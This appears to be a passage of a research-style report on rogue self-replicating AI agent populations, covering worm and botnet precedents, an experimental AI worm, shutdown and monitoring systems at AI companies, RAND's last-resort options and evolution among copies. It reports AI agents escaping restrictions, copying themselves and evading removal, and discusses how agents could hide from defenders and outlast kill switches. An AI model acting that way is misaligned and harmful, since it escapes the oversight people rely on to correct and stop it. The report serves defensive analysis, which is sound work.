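The comparison with cancer fails in two other ways, one that helps defenders and one that helps the agents. A company can shut down an entire data center and restart it from clean backups, which a doctor can't do with a patient. But agents that had copied themselves elsewhere would survive the shutdown, whereas a tumor almost always dies with its host.

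### Planning, trading and choosing hosts

Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at HIM Business School, told Live Science that Palisade's agent was "more a worm with a planner attached". Because such an agent can plan, its *b* and *d* are not fixed by biology. It could stop copying while defenders are searching, so that its R looks low, and start again when they stop. It could also wait until it had many copies in different places before doing anything noticeable. But planning can also reduce growth. One of the models that Air and colleagues tested often refused to go on, which no virus does.

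Unlike viruses and invasive plants, agents could also choose their hosts. An agent that noticed a security scan could move to another provider before anyone removed it, or pick hosts in countries where the police rarely act. Trying to remove it from one place might then only drive it to another, whereas vaccinating a town reduces the number of people a virus can infect. Each move would still take time and create traffic that defenders could notice.

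Agents able to rent machines could reach a larger population than agents that only break into them. The population levels off at K × (1 − d/b), where K is the number of suitable machines. If agents only break in, K includes only poorly defended machines. Agents with money could also use any machine that someone is willing to rent out. There are many more of those, but the agents would then depend on sellers who can refuse their business.

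Defenders can also plan. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, expects an internet full of attacking and defending agents, and suggests that people may need to release their own agents that work like white blood cells. These could raise *d* at machine speed, which human security teams cannot do. But they would need access to a great many computers, and they might attack the systems they are meant to protect, as an immune system sometimes attacks its own body.

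## Computer worms and botnets as precedents

Defenders have spent decades trying to remove programs that copy themselves between computers without permission. A worm spreads this way by itself, without anyone having to open a file. A botnet is a network of hacked machines that an attacker controls, usually through a command server that sends them instructions. Some botnets grow through worms, and others through infected email attachments or apps.

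### Central and peer-to-peer control

In a centrally controlled botnet, all the machines take orders from a few command servers. If police seize those servers, or the web addresses that lead to them, the machines stay infected but get no more orders. In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine knows the addresses of some of the others and passes orders on to them. Seizing one machine has almost no effect because the rest can still reach each other. Defenders have to cut off most of the network at about the same time, usually in many countries, or the remaining machines reconnect.

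In a peer-to-peer botnet, each machine has to accept messages from machines it has never dealt with, so researchers can join the network, map it and sometimes feed it false information.

### What ended past outbreaks

Most of the sizes in this table are rough. Investigators often count internet addresses, but one machine can use several addresses and a whole office can share one.

| Outbreak | Size | Active | What ended it or failed to |
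|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | about 6,000 machines | a few days in November 1988 | administrators shared fixes |
| Conficker | several million | from November 2008 | defenders blocked its orders, but infections lasted for years |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million | 2011 to June 2014 | police and security firms took over the peer-to-peer network |
| Mirai | about 600,000 at its peak | from August 2016 | its makers pleaded guilty, but others kept using the code |
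| Emotet | 1.6 million in under a year | 2014 to January 2021, then from November 2021 | police seized its servers, but it returned |
| BadBox 2.0 | over 10 million | disclosed in 2025 | companies cut off only part of it |
| Aisuru | 300,000 to 4 million | from 2024 | authorities seized servers in March 2026 |
| Kimwolf | about 2 million | from 2025 | the same operation |

Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, programmed his worm to check whether a machine already had a copy. If it did, the worm still installed another copy one time in seven, so that administrators could not keep it out by making machines falsely report that they had one. Copies piled up until the machines became extremely slow, and administrators noticed within hours. The common estimate of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the internet at the time, was largely a guess.

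Conficker spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched about a month earlier. Each day it checked a new list of web addresses for instructions, and a coalition of companies and researchers blocked or registered those addresses first. The worm's makers tried to get around this in a later version with a far longer list and peer-to-peer control. They seem to have abandoned the worm after a last update in April 2009. Nearly a million machines were still infected six years later, according to a 2015 study by Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, who also found that national clean-up campaigns had no visible effect.

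The worm is probably the closest precedent for a rogue AI population, since nobody directed it and nobody could switch it off everywhere. It did fairly little harm in those years because it could only copy itself and wait for instructions, whereas an AI agent in the same position would keep choosing what to do.

GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer botnet, stole bank logins and, by the FBI's estimate, cost its victims more than $100 million. Earlier attempts to dismantle it had failed. In June 2014, police from about ten countries and several security firms fed its machines false lists of peers, which led them to servers the defenders controlled. Within about six weeks criminals had released a new version, but it stayed much smaller. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom US prosecutors named as the botnet's leader, is still free.

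Mirai infected cameras and home routers whose owners had never changed the factory password. It reached about 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling roughly every 75 minutes. Restarting a device erased the program, but an unprotected device usually caught it again within minutes. One of its makers published the code in September 2016, so three people pleading guilty a year later did not stop it. In 2025, its descendant Aisuru produced some of the largest floods of junk traffic ever recorded.

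In January 2021 police from eight countries seized hundreds of servers that controlled the Emotet botnet. They used the servers to send infected machines an update that deleted the program in April. Emotet was back by November, because the operators of another botnet, TrickBot, had installed it on machines they already controlled. It faded after 2023 without another takedown of that size.

The biggest recent botnets consist mostly of cheap devices. BadBox 2.0 runs on uncertified Android products such as TV boxes, many infected before anyone bought them. Kimwolf reached devices behind home routers through commercial proxy services already running in those homes. This suggests that routers are a weaker barrier than assumed in the earlier estimate that only one gaming PC in a hundred accepts outside connections.

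### Why weak infections can persist

Many computer viruses of the 1990s lingered for months or years on a tiny share of machines. Standard epidemic theory has trouble explaining this, because it predicts that an infection will either spread widely or die out. In 2001 Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani proposed in *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* that the viruses persisted because connections are spread unevenly among computers.

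Let *k* be the number of links that a machine has, and let infectiousness be the rate at which an infection crosses one link, divided by the rate at which owners clean a machine. In their model, cleaned machines can catch the infection again, and the infection persists if its infectiousness is above

threshold = average of k ÷ average of k²

Suppose 1,000 machines have eight links each. The threshold for an infection to persist is 8 ÷ 64, or 0.125. If 990 of them instead have four links and ten have 400, the average is still about eight, but the threshold drops to about 0.005, so a program 25 times less infectious could persist. The highly connected machines catch the infection often and pass it to many others, which sustains it even though most machines rarely spread it.

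In a scale-free network, a few machines have a very large number of links. As the network grows, the average of *k*² grows without limit, so the threshold tends to zero and an infection can persist however weakly it spreads.

The result holds exactly only for an infinitely large network. In any real network, the threshold is small but above zero. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani also found, in *Epidemic dynamics and endemic states in complex networks*, that the usual threshold returns in networks where highly connected machines are extremely rare. Even when a weak infection persists, it may infect few machines. In one of their networks, where each new machine joins with three links, an infectiousness of 0.1 leaves about 7% of machines infected, and an infectiousness of 0.05 leaves about 0.25%.

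The model also assumes that its links are the routes the program uses to spread. That fits a virus that spreads through address books, but Mirai tried internet addresses more or less at random, so its spread did not depend on well-connected machines. The model gives every machine the same clean-up rate, although professional staff usually monitor the most connected ones.

Protecting those machines also helps most. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, argues that protecting machines at random does little in such networks unless nearly all of them are protected, while protecting the few with the most links can restore the epidemic threshold. For AI agents, the equivalent of these highly linked machines would be places like Artifactory, the shared software store through which OpenAI's agents found each other in 2026.

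### A worm that plans its own attacks

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an experimental worm built by researchers at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, Cambridge and the company ServiceNow. The worm runs on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one A100 GPU, and nobody gave it instructions after a run began. The researchers tested it on a network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company network.

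The researchers made the network easy to attack. Every machine had at least one planted security flaw, taken from lists of common real-world flaws, and could reach every other machine. None had antivirus software, an active firewall or intrusion detection. The researchers acknowledge that this setup tests whether the worm can attack a flawed machine, not whether it could find the few flawed machines on a well-kept network.

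Over the 15 runs the worm made 954 attempts. It identified the right flaw in 785, gained full control of the machine in 346 and installed a working copy in 306, about a third of all attempts. Most of the failures after it had found the flaw came from badly written attack code. In an average run it broke into 23.1 machines, and the longest chain of copies went through seven generations. The preprint puts the share of the network it broke into at 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 flaws it identified on average.

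Only five of the 33 machines were meant to have a GPU. Copies on the other 28 sent their requests to a model running elsewhere. To save hardware, the researchers ran the model for all the main experiments on a shared pool of their own GPUs, which probably made the worm look faster than it would be in practice. In a separate test, the worm installed the model on a machine with a real GPU in 22 of 32 attempts. The worm could therefore spread and could install its own model, but the two were not shown in the same experiment. It also copied itself using tools that people had built, because the model kept making errors without them.

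The worm took about five days to reach half of the network. It needed hundreds of calls to the model for each target, whereas an ordinary worm tries the same attack everywhere at once. But it could adapt, and on a few occasions it rewrote its own code to get past local security controls, although nobody had told it to improve itself.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also claims that each additional infection costs the attacker nothing. This is true in terms of money, because the owners of the hacked machines pay for the hardware and electricity. It was already nearly true of older worms, as the preprint says. But the new worm can also devise a separate attack for each machine at no extra cost to the attacker, which used to take a skilled person's time.

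Although infections cost no money, each attack takes time on a hacked GPU. These GPUs are scarce, so attacking one machine delays an attack on another. Each attempt also creates traffic that defenders could notice.

The preprint argues that the worm has no single point of failure, because copies that lose one GPU machine can switch to another. But if defenders shut down every GPU machine serving the worm, the copies on cameras and ordinary servers would have no AI model to direct them. The worm therefore depends on these machines much as a botnet depends on its command servers, though there can be several GPU machines and the worm can add more.

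### The November 2026 reports

Criminals already use AI agents to break into computers, but the tools in recent reports do not copy themselves. The main one is ARTEX, free software for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses). The FBI alert *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) warns that various criminals have used it since at least August. A person sets a goal in ordinary language and the agents do most of the rest. Some intrusions took under three hours from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

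ARTEX has no model of its own, so its users connect it to an outside one, most often from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developer took the software down on 8 October after reports of abuse, but copies and modified versions were already circulating, much as happened with Mirai's code. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet.

One of the alert's largest numbers is uncertain. According to the alert, a breach affecting customers of ConnectWise, a software company, "enabled access to" more than 2,250 customer accounts. A version of the text published six days later in Salina Post's *FBI warning* (2026) mentions only attempts to sign in to them, and those attempts may well have failed.

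Three days after the FBI's alert, the Google Threat Intelligence Group published its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). The group had found a system it calls exploit_agent on a server that its operators had left exposed. When a software company releases a security update, exploit_agent compares the old and new code, works out what flaw the update fixes, writes an attack and launches it against sites that have not yet updated.

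*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes this as an attack with no human at any stage. Google makes the narrower claim that attackers have for the first time left both finding and exploiting flaws to AI systems, "without a human in the loop". A full intrusion also includes moving through the victim's network and stealing data. The server held stolen data and scripts for those later steps, but NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not say how many victims there were. Google also does not show that an attack written by exploit_agent led to the thefts.

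Both organizations describe tools that are fast and easy to notice. Google's analysts write that the tools "trade stealth for velocity", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), and expect them to become stealthier. The FBI warns that noisy traffic may set off alarms too late for defenders to respond. But it also observed security software blocking attempts to reach the central servers of a Windows network. The Toronto worm never encountered such software.

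### How far the comparison holds

An ordinary bot program is usually smaller than a megabyte and runs on almost anything. The smallest model discussed so far that could drive a capable agent takes up about 14 gigabytes, at least 14,000 times as much, and needs a good graphics card to run at a useful speed. BadBox 2.0's ten million devices are mostly TV boxes, and probably none of them could run such a model. The largest botnets are therefore poor evidence that agents carrying their own model could become as numerous.

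Emotet is a better guide, because it infected ordinary Windows computers. If one in a thousand of its 1.6 million victims had a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, that would be 1,600 machines, and if one in a hundred did, it would be 16,000. Office computers rarely have such a card, so the lower figure seems more likely. That figure is also close to the upper end of the earlier estimate for gaming PCs that an agent could break into directly.

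An agent could get around the shortage of GPUs by running small programs on many devices and sending the hard questions to a model elsewhere, as the Toronto worm did. That model could be a commercial one that somebody else pays for. Help Net Security reports that a botnet using leaked credentials made millions of calls to AI models in about 24 hours before the credentials were revoked. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes an operation that used stolen keys to AI services to run models that helped it find more keys. Amazon's researchers called the operation self-sustaining, but Amazon attributed it to groups linked to China, so people were presumably in charge.

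The provider of a rented model can still cut off access, in this case by canceling the stolen keys. An attacker with a steady supply of new keys could continue for longer, but only while the companies are slow to notice.

An AI agent's ability to change its approach helps it most where a patch would have stopped an older worm. Conficker lasted for years with a fixed set of attacks, and many owners never applied a patch that had existed since before the worm did. Against machines like those, an agent gains little from changing its approach. Its flexibility would matter more on better-maintained networks, but there is little evidence of how agents perform there. The Toronto network had no defenses, and neither the FBI nor Google has published success rates against defended targets.

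Police could not rely on some of the methods that worked against botnets. A rogue population would have no makers to arrest, and it might have no command server like the one police used to send a deletion order to Emotet. Police could still mislead copies that coordinate with each other, as they did with GameOver Zeus. The Toronto worm's copies shared stolen passwords and lists of targets, so defenders who gained access to that exchange could learn which machines the worm had taken over.

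## How hard it would be to remove a rogue AI population

Removing a rogue population could mean containment, suppression or eradication. Containment means the population stops spreading, though existing copies may keep running. Suppression means defenders keep it small through continuing effort. Eradication means no copies are left and none return. By these definitions, police suppressed the GameOver Zeus botnet, because criminals rebuilt it but the new version stayed much smaller.

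Defenders suppress a population by holding its reproduction number below 1, but the number can rise again if they relax. Eradication also requires that nobody restarts the population.

### Why eradication may be impossible

Nobody can recall an open-weight model's files, so even if defenders stop every running copy of a rogue agent, anyone who has the files and a harness can start a new one.

Eradicating one particular agent is more realistic. Its memory, accounts and list of hacked machines exist only on the machines that ran its copies and in any backups. If defenders destroy all of those, a new agent built on the same model would start with no money and no stolen access. Its population would also be small at first, and small populations often die out by chance.

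Defenders would also struggle to know when they had removed every copy. If they have a 20% chance each month of finding any given surviving copy, they have a 7% chance of missing it for a whole year, and it takes 21 months for that chance to fall below 1%. They might never find a copy on a disk that is not plugged in.

### Who can cut off each kind of population

The times in this table are rough estimates, because nobody has had to remove such a population.

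| Where the agents run | Who can stop them | Time to remove most of them | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model provider's interface | the provider | hours once it knows, but days to months to notice | OpenAI's incidents of 2026 |
| Rented cloud GPUs | cloud companies | days at cooperative companies, months elsewhere | takedowns of criminal hosts |
| Hacked machines | each owner, with help from police and security firms | weeks in companies, years on neglected machines | intrusion statistics, Conficker |
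| Helpers' own hardware | police with a warrant | months to years | the Chapman case |

A provider can close individual accounts, but it has to find the agents first. It can also switch off a whole model, which stops even the agents nobody has found but cuts off every paying customer too. A government can evidently make a provider cut off a model. In June 2026 Anthropic cut access to some of its models after a US government order on national-security grounds, which Wallis (2026) criticized in *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*.

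Noticing the agents takes longer. OpenAI needed months to discover some of its own incidents, and on a public interface a rogue agent would be one customer among millions. In November 2026 Anthropic opened a public beta of a system that looks for misuse across many requests instead of judging each one separately. The system is for businesses that don't let Anthropic keep their conversations. Abdullahi writes in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* that the customer's security team reviews whatever the system flags, so the speed of the response depends on that team.

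An agent's harness could also switch to another company's model if one company cut it off, as Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would be certain to work. That seems too strong for agents that need the best models, since few companies offer them and those companies could warn each other. His conclusion is more convincing for agents that can manage with an open-weight model.

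If agents run on rented GPUs, the cloud company can switch off their machine in minutes. Finding the right machine is harder, because many other customers also keep their GPUs constantly busy. Investigators would probably start from payments or from a captured copy of an agent, whose accounts could lead to other copies. If a stablecoin issuer froze the agents' money, those that pay by the hour would soon lose their machines. Clearing agents from the hundreds of small hosts would take longest, especially in countries that don't cooperate.

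Each owner of a hacked machine has to act before the agent is gone, so removal can take years. If infections with the Conficker worm fell from about four million to one million in six years, they halved only every three years. An agent that runs its own model on the hacked machine should be easier to remove, because it keeps an expensive graphics card busy and the owner is likely to notice.

When people willingly host a rogue agent on their own machines, police have to identify each person and get a warrant to remove it. In a comparable case, Christina Chapman hosted laptops for North Korean workers for about three years. A population that relied on such hosts could hardly grow beyond the number of people willing to help, but it could last a long time.

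A population might use all of these. If 95% of the agents ran on providers' interfaces and 5% on helpers' machines, defenders could remove most of them in a day and still be looking for the rest years later.

### Copying speed and detection speed

Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each. Companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm Mandiant that Air and colleagues cite. An agent that tries to copy itself once an hour could make 240 attempts in that time.

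To keep the reproduction number below 1, defenders have to remove each agent, on average, within

longest tolerable life = time per attempt ÷ success rate

If each copy makes one attempt an hour, defenders would have on average between three hours (at Palisade's 33% success rate) and three days (at its 1.4% rate) to remove a copy before it makes another. The Toronto worm took about five days to reach half of its network and doubled roughly every 30 hours, so defenders would have a little under two days.

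All of these times are much shorter than 10 days. But the success rates come from undefended machines. A 10-day response would be fast enough only if fewer than one attempt in 240, or about 0.4%, succeeded. The success rate against ordinary defended machines could be above or below that.

Air and colleagues list large file transfers, unusual GPU use, newly started model-serving programs and network scanning as signs of a self-replicating agent that defenders could look for. Electricity use and payments are others. These differ in how soon they appear:

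- The file transfer comes before the copy works and can take minutes or hours, so an automatic alarm could prevent the copy from ever starting.
- GPU load begins when the copy does and continues for as long as it works.
- A gaming PC drawing 500 watts around the clock uses about 40% as much electricity as an average American household. The owner might learn this only from the next bill.
- Payments for rented machines recur, and the records can connect one agent to others.

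The agents in Palisade's tests transferred files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders could not rely on one fixed pattern to detect them. If someone was monitoring the network, large model transfers and GPUs running all day would stand out most at a place like a school or an accounting firm, which rarely has a reason for either.

An alarm doesn't remove anything by itself. In June 2026 OpenAI's monitoring flagged agents scanning its network, and staff let the test continue.

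### Shutdown systems at AI companies

The same delay occurred in September 2026, when a model in training at OpenAI reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The monitoring system detected this and a person acknowledged the alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, and staff were confused about whether it should have. They stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

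OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for stopping research jobs, which the company announced in November. Every job has an identification number, and before a model produces output, the software that runs it checks whether that job still has permission. If someone has stopped the job, the software blocks the request, so stopping a job doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly to cope with the volume of requests.

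If Control Room breaks down or an attacker tampers with it, all requests fail until it is working again. This rule already covers research on OpenAI's most advanced models. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, OpenAI also keeps checking for models that run outside the system. That check could catch a case like the model version that staff missed after the July attack. Control Room covers only research. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its public service is more centralized and that it can already take models there offline.

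OpenAI's staff must now pause flagged activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. Palisade's fastest copies took about that long. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

A fast shutdown only helps if someone notices the problem. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each ten times. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight consistently. The attacks were specially designed, so the monitoring may do better against ordinary misbehavior. METR also spent three weeks attacking the system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

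These systems also cover only the company's own servers. Control Room can refuse permission only to software that requests it, and a copy running on someone else's machine would not request it. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* makes the same point about open models on outside hardware. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which blocks the credentials an agent uses. It could stop a rogue agent from using a customer's stolen credentials, but the agent would keep running.

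Developers' shutdown systems therefore do most to prevent escapes and end rogue deployments. They can do little about a population that already runs elsewhere.

### Last resorts

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice against an AI that has spread worldwide. Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, assumes that the AI threatens human survival and can keep running without people to maintain its hardware, which is far beyond anything in the replication experiments. He leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data center, which he has said elsewhere could be "trivially easy".

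The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the ground, which creates an electromagnetic pulse that can destroy electronics. Vermeer gives several reasons to doubt it:

- Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the field inside to a tenth, and data centers may be similarly well shielded.
- A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometers, so reaching a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions.
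- The pulses would wreck power grids and communications that people need in order to fight the AI.
- Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

Shutting down the internet would be less violent, but Vermeer doubts that the United States could do it alone. One method is to make the largest network companies withdraw the routes that direct traffic, but most of those companies are probably based abroad. Another is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organizations operate those servers, nine of them American. Stored copies of the address records would keep most names working for about a day, and a capable AI might not need names.

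Physically disconnecting the whole internet looks infeasible to him because there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and the main groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic.

Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the AI. Copies with their own weights would keep running on their machines, and people would have to find them without using the internet. Only agents that use a provider's model would stop immediately, and the provider could have cut them off without a shutdown.

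Vermeer's remaining option is to use other AI tools against the rogue AI. He imagines "digital vermin" that copy themselves and use up the computing power a rogue AI needs, and a "hunter/killer" AI that finds the rogue and deletes it. A hunter may need so much independence to succeed that people can no longer control it. But it could use whole data centers, while the rogue AI would have to rely on hijacked machines. Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, though he calls them highly speculative.

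There is a small precedent for using one self-replicating program to remove another. In 2003 somebody released the Welchia worm, which broke into Windows computers, deleted another worm called Blaster and tried to install the missing patch. Welchia's traffic slowed many networks, so administrators had to remove it as well.

Vermeer concludes that none of the three options he examines is likely to be reliable, and that governments should therefore concentrate on prevention and on planning together in advance. His doubts matter less for the smaller populations that seem possible today, because defenders could use targeted measures that he left out.

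He is more hopeful about protecting likely targets. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligent AI would still be bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics. Both views can be right, since a society could defend its power grid against rogue agents even if it could not find them all.

### RAND's exercises

RAND also ran a two-hour exercise to test how officials might respond (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). It ran the exercise four times with 50 participants in total, 17 of them current or former government officials and most of the rest analysts. The participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council. At the start of the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible.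 A week later, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and are spreading worldwide.

The participants' main difficulty was deciding whom to blame for the attack. If China had launched it, they wanted to prepare for military confrontation. If it came from a rogue AI, they wanted China's help in locking down networks, and they thought it would be very hard to do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised.

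Many participants thought that the government lacked the means to respond. They wanted a way to analyze an AI model quickly, a plan for shutting down selected systems, backups for essential services, and communications that the agents could not have compromised. They also wanted a back channel to China on rogue AI, set up before any crisis. In two runs they discussed whether to ask civilians to destroy dangerous machines, but did not agree.

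The exercises provide little evidence about whether such an attack is likely or would be unstoppable, because in the script the agents had already spread everywhere. They are better evidence about delay, since the script allowed a week to identify the attacker. At the Toronto worm's early pace, a population would grow about fiftyfold in that time if it had enough machines to infect.

### Proposed defenses

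Identity checks on compute buyers would make it harder for agents to rent GPUs. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Such checks would also create records that could link one agent's machines to another's. They would not affect hacked machines or hardware that human helpers already own, and a helper with a real passport could pass them. Small hosts abroad might not check at all.

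A stricter version would put the check in the chip. Axios describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid license. In principle, this could stop an agent running on a hacked server or on a computer in a helper's home. But it would not cover the millions of chips already in use. The proposal also concerns cutting-edge AI chips, and a small model can run on a gaming card. The countries with access to cutting-edge chips would have to agree to the scheme, and whoever issued the licenses could also switch off lawful users' chips.

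Some lawmakers want AI agents to be identifiable. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, complained that nobody can see the agents on today's networks "or verify who built them", ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* reports. A bill introduced in September 2026, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the US standards agency develop standards for controlling agents. Identification would help most with forgotten agents, because whoever found one could contact its owner. A rogue agent would have no reason to identify itself, so identification would hinder it only if banks, marketplaces and hosting companies refused to deal with unidentified agents.

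Faster patching makes break-ins rarer, and it works best together with faster detection. An agent that tries to break in once an hour, succeeds 6% of the time and survives for 10 days has a reproduction number of about 14, so defenders would have to make 93% of the suitable machines immune to stop the growth. If faster detection cut its survival to two days, the number would fall to about 3 and they would need to protect only 65%. These figures assume that a patched machine stays immune. Patching also does not remove an agent that is already inside.

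At least some participants in every RAND exercise argued that defenders would need their own AI. Defenders have some advantages, because the best closed models are months ahead of anything a rogue agent could download, and large companies have far more compute. Their AI could inspect file transfers and GPU use around the clock and isolate a machine within minutes, which would meet even the three-hour limit. It would sometimes isolate the wrong machine, so companies would have to decide in advance how much disruption they could accept.

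Defensive AI also needs access to the machines running rogue copies. Cloud companies can already inspect or switch off their own machines, and security firms can act on their customers' computers. Nobody has this access to an unmaintained PC whose owner pays for no security service, so the last copies would probably survive on such PCs.

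## Natural selection among copies

If every copy of a rogue agent were identical, a countermeasure that worked against one would work against all of them. When copies differ, the ones it misses survive and multiply, so the population can become resistant even if no individual agent learns anything.

### Three conditions

The biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of natural selection. The principles don't mention genes, so they can apply to software:

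- Individuals differ from one another (variation).
- Some of the differences affect how well individuals survive or reproduce.
- Offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive or reproduce (inheritance).

AI agents easily meet the condition that individuals differ in how well they survive and reproduce. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.6-27B made a working copy in 27% of its runs and Qwen3.5-35B in none. Agents also meet the inheritance condition, because a copy of a file contains everything in the original.

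Natural selection requires heritable differences between copies, which are difficult to produce when an AI agent copies itself. Computers check transferred files for errors, so a 14-gigabyte file of weights normally arrives unchanged. Some copies will do better than others because they run on better machines, but their own copies don't inherit that advantage. Nor do they inherit the differences in behavior from run to run that arise because a language model picks its words partly at random. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) concludes that a model that replicates by copying its own weights file does not evolve.

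### Where heritable differences could come from

An agent is more than its weights, and its other parts change more easily.

| What changes | How it could change | Does a copy inherit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | the agent rewrites or shortens them | yes, if it copies the new text |
| Memory files | they grow as the agent works | yes, if it copies them |
| Harness | the agent or an update alters the code | yes, unless the copy installs a fresh version |
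| Underlying model | the agent switches to another model | yes, if the setting that names the model is copied |
| Weights, through fine-tuning (further training) | the agent trains its model on new data | yes, unless the copy downloads the original weights |
| Any of these, through deliberate self-modification | the agent tries a change and keeps what works | yes, if it saves the change in files that it copies |

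Text is the easiest part of an agent to change, so instructions and memory would probably vary most among copies. A personality self-replicator consists almost entirely of such text, so it might evolve faster than an agent that carries its own weights. However, if a provider updates the model that all the agents rent, they all change at once, so the update creates no variation for selection to act on.

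Agents that copied themselves by downloading their model's public weights, as some of Palisade's agents did, would not pass on any fine-tuning to their copies.

Biological mutations are random, and animals mostly don't inherit what their parents learned. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research points out that evolving AI systems could inherit acquired traits and improve themselves by design. They could therefore adapt much faster than organisms, although an agent that redesigns itself can also break something that worked.

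### How much a small advantage matters

Suppose a variant's numbers grow 5% a week faster than those of its rival. After 52 weeks, its numbers relative to the rival's have risen by

1.05⁵² ≈ 12.6

If the variant starts as 1% of the population, it makes up about 11% after one year and 62% after two, whether the total population is growing or shrinking.

A new variant starts as a single copy, though, and can die out by bad luck. In a population of constant size whose agents last ten days on average, a variant that gains its 5% advantage by copying faster has about a 7% chance of becoming established. Most such variants would disappear unless the same change arose repeatedly or an agent gave it to many copies at once. Defenders could also change their methods during the year and cancel the advantage.

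### Evolution in digital populations

Researchers have watched programs evolve for decades, though early attempts failed because the programs were fragile. *Ab Initio Modeling of Ecosystems with Artificial Life* describes self-replicating programs that overwrote their neighbors while copying themselves, so whole populations quickly died out.

Around 1990, the ecologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a system in which small programs compete for memory and processing time. It began with one hand-written ancestor and produced tens of thousands of distinct programs, according to *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Some became parasites, which nobody had designed. *Models of Extinction* reports that these stole resources from other programs to copy themselves more efficiently, while other programs cooperated.

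Avida, built in 1993, extended the idea by letting programs earn processing time for solving logic puzzles, which they evolved the ability to do. *Evolvability tradeoffs in emergent digital replicators* (2015) calls Avida an instance of Darwinian evolution rather than a simulation of it, because its programs meet all three conditions. Both systems needed a hand-written ancestor, but *Computational Life* (2024) reports self-replicators that emerged without one from simple interactions between programs.

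The programs in Tierra and Avida ran in environments built for them, and the designers deliberately added copying errors. The programs are therefore better evidence about what happens if rogue agents vary enough to evolve than about whether they would. Parasites might appear among rogue agents too, for example copies that use other copies' GPUs or money and contribute nothing. Such copies could spread while weakening the whole population.

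Hintze tested evolution in language models, using a program that trains a tiny model to recite the program's own text. The recited text, including any mistakes, becomes the program that trains the next model. His starting model had about 27,000 parameters, a millionth of the number in Qwen3.6-27B, and only 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. In a population of 100, selection raised this to 92% within 16 generations, mainly through two mutations that spread to every surviving model. The population nearly died out along the way, falling to seven working models in one generation.

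In a longer experiment, Hintze added a controller for a simple block-catching game to the program and selected models by their score. The lineage had a perfect controller after 107 steps. Another lineage carried 100 facts that had no effect on selection, and without selection to preserve them, 26 contained errors after 300 generations.

Hintze also tried selecting models for speed alone. One mutant was very fast because it barely trained its offspring, and it filled 99 of the 100 parent slots for the next generation. None of those offspring could replicate, and the population was extinct one generation later.

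### When copying is too inaccurate

Variation helps a population adapt, but too much of it destroys what the population inherits. The chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the limit, now called the error threshold, in 1971. Let *Q* be the chance that a copy has no damaging change, and let *σ* be the number of copies an intact version makes for each one a damaged version makes. The intact version persists only if

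σ × Q > 1

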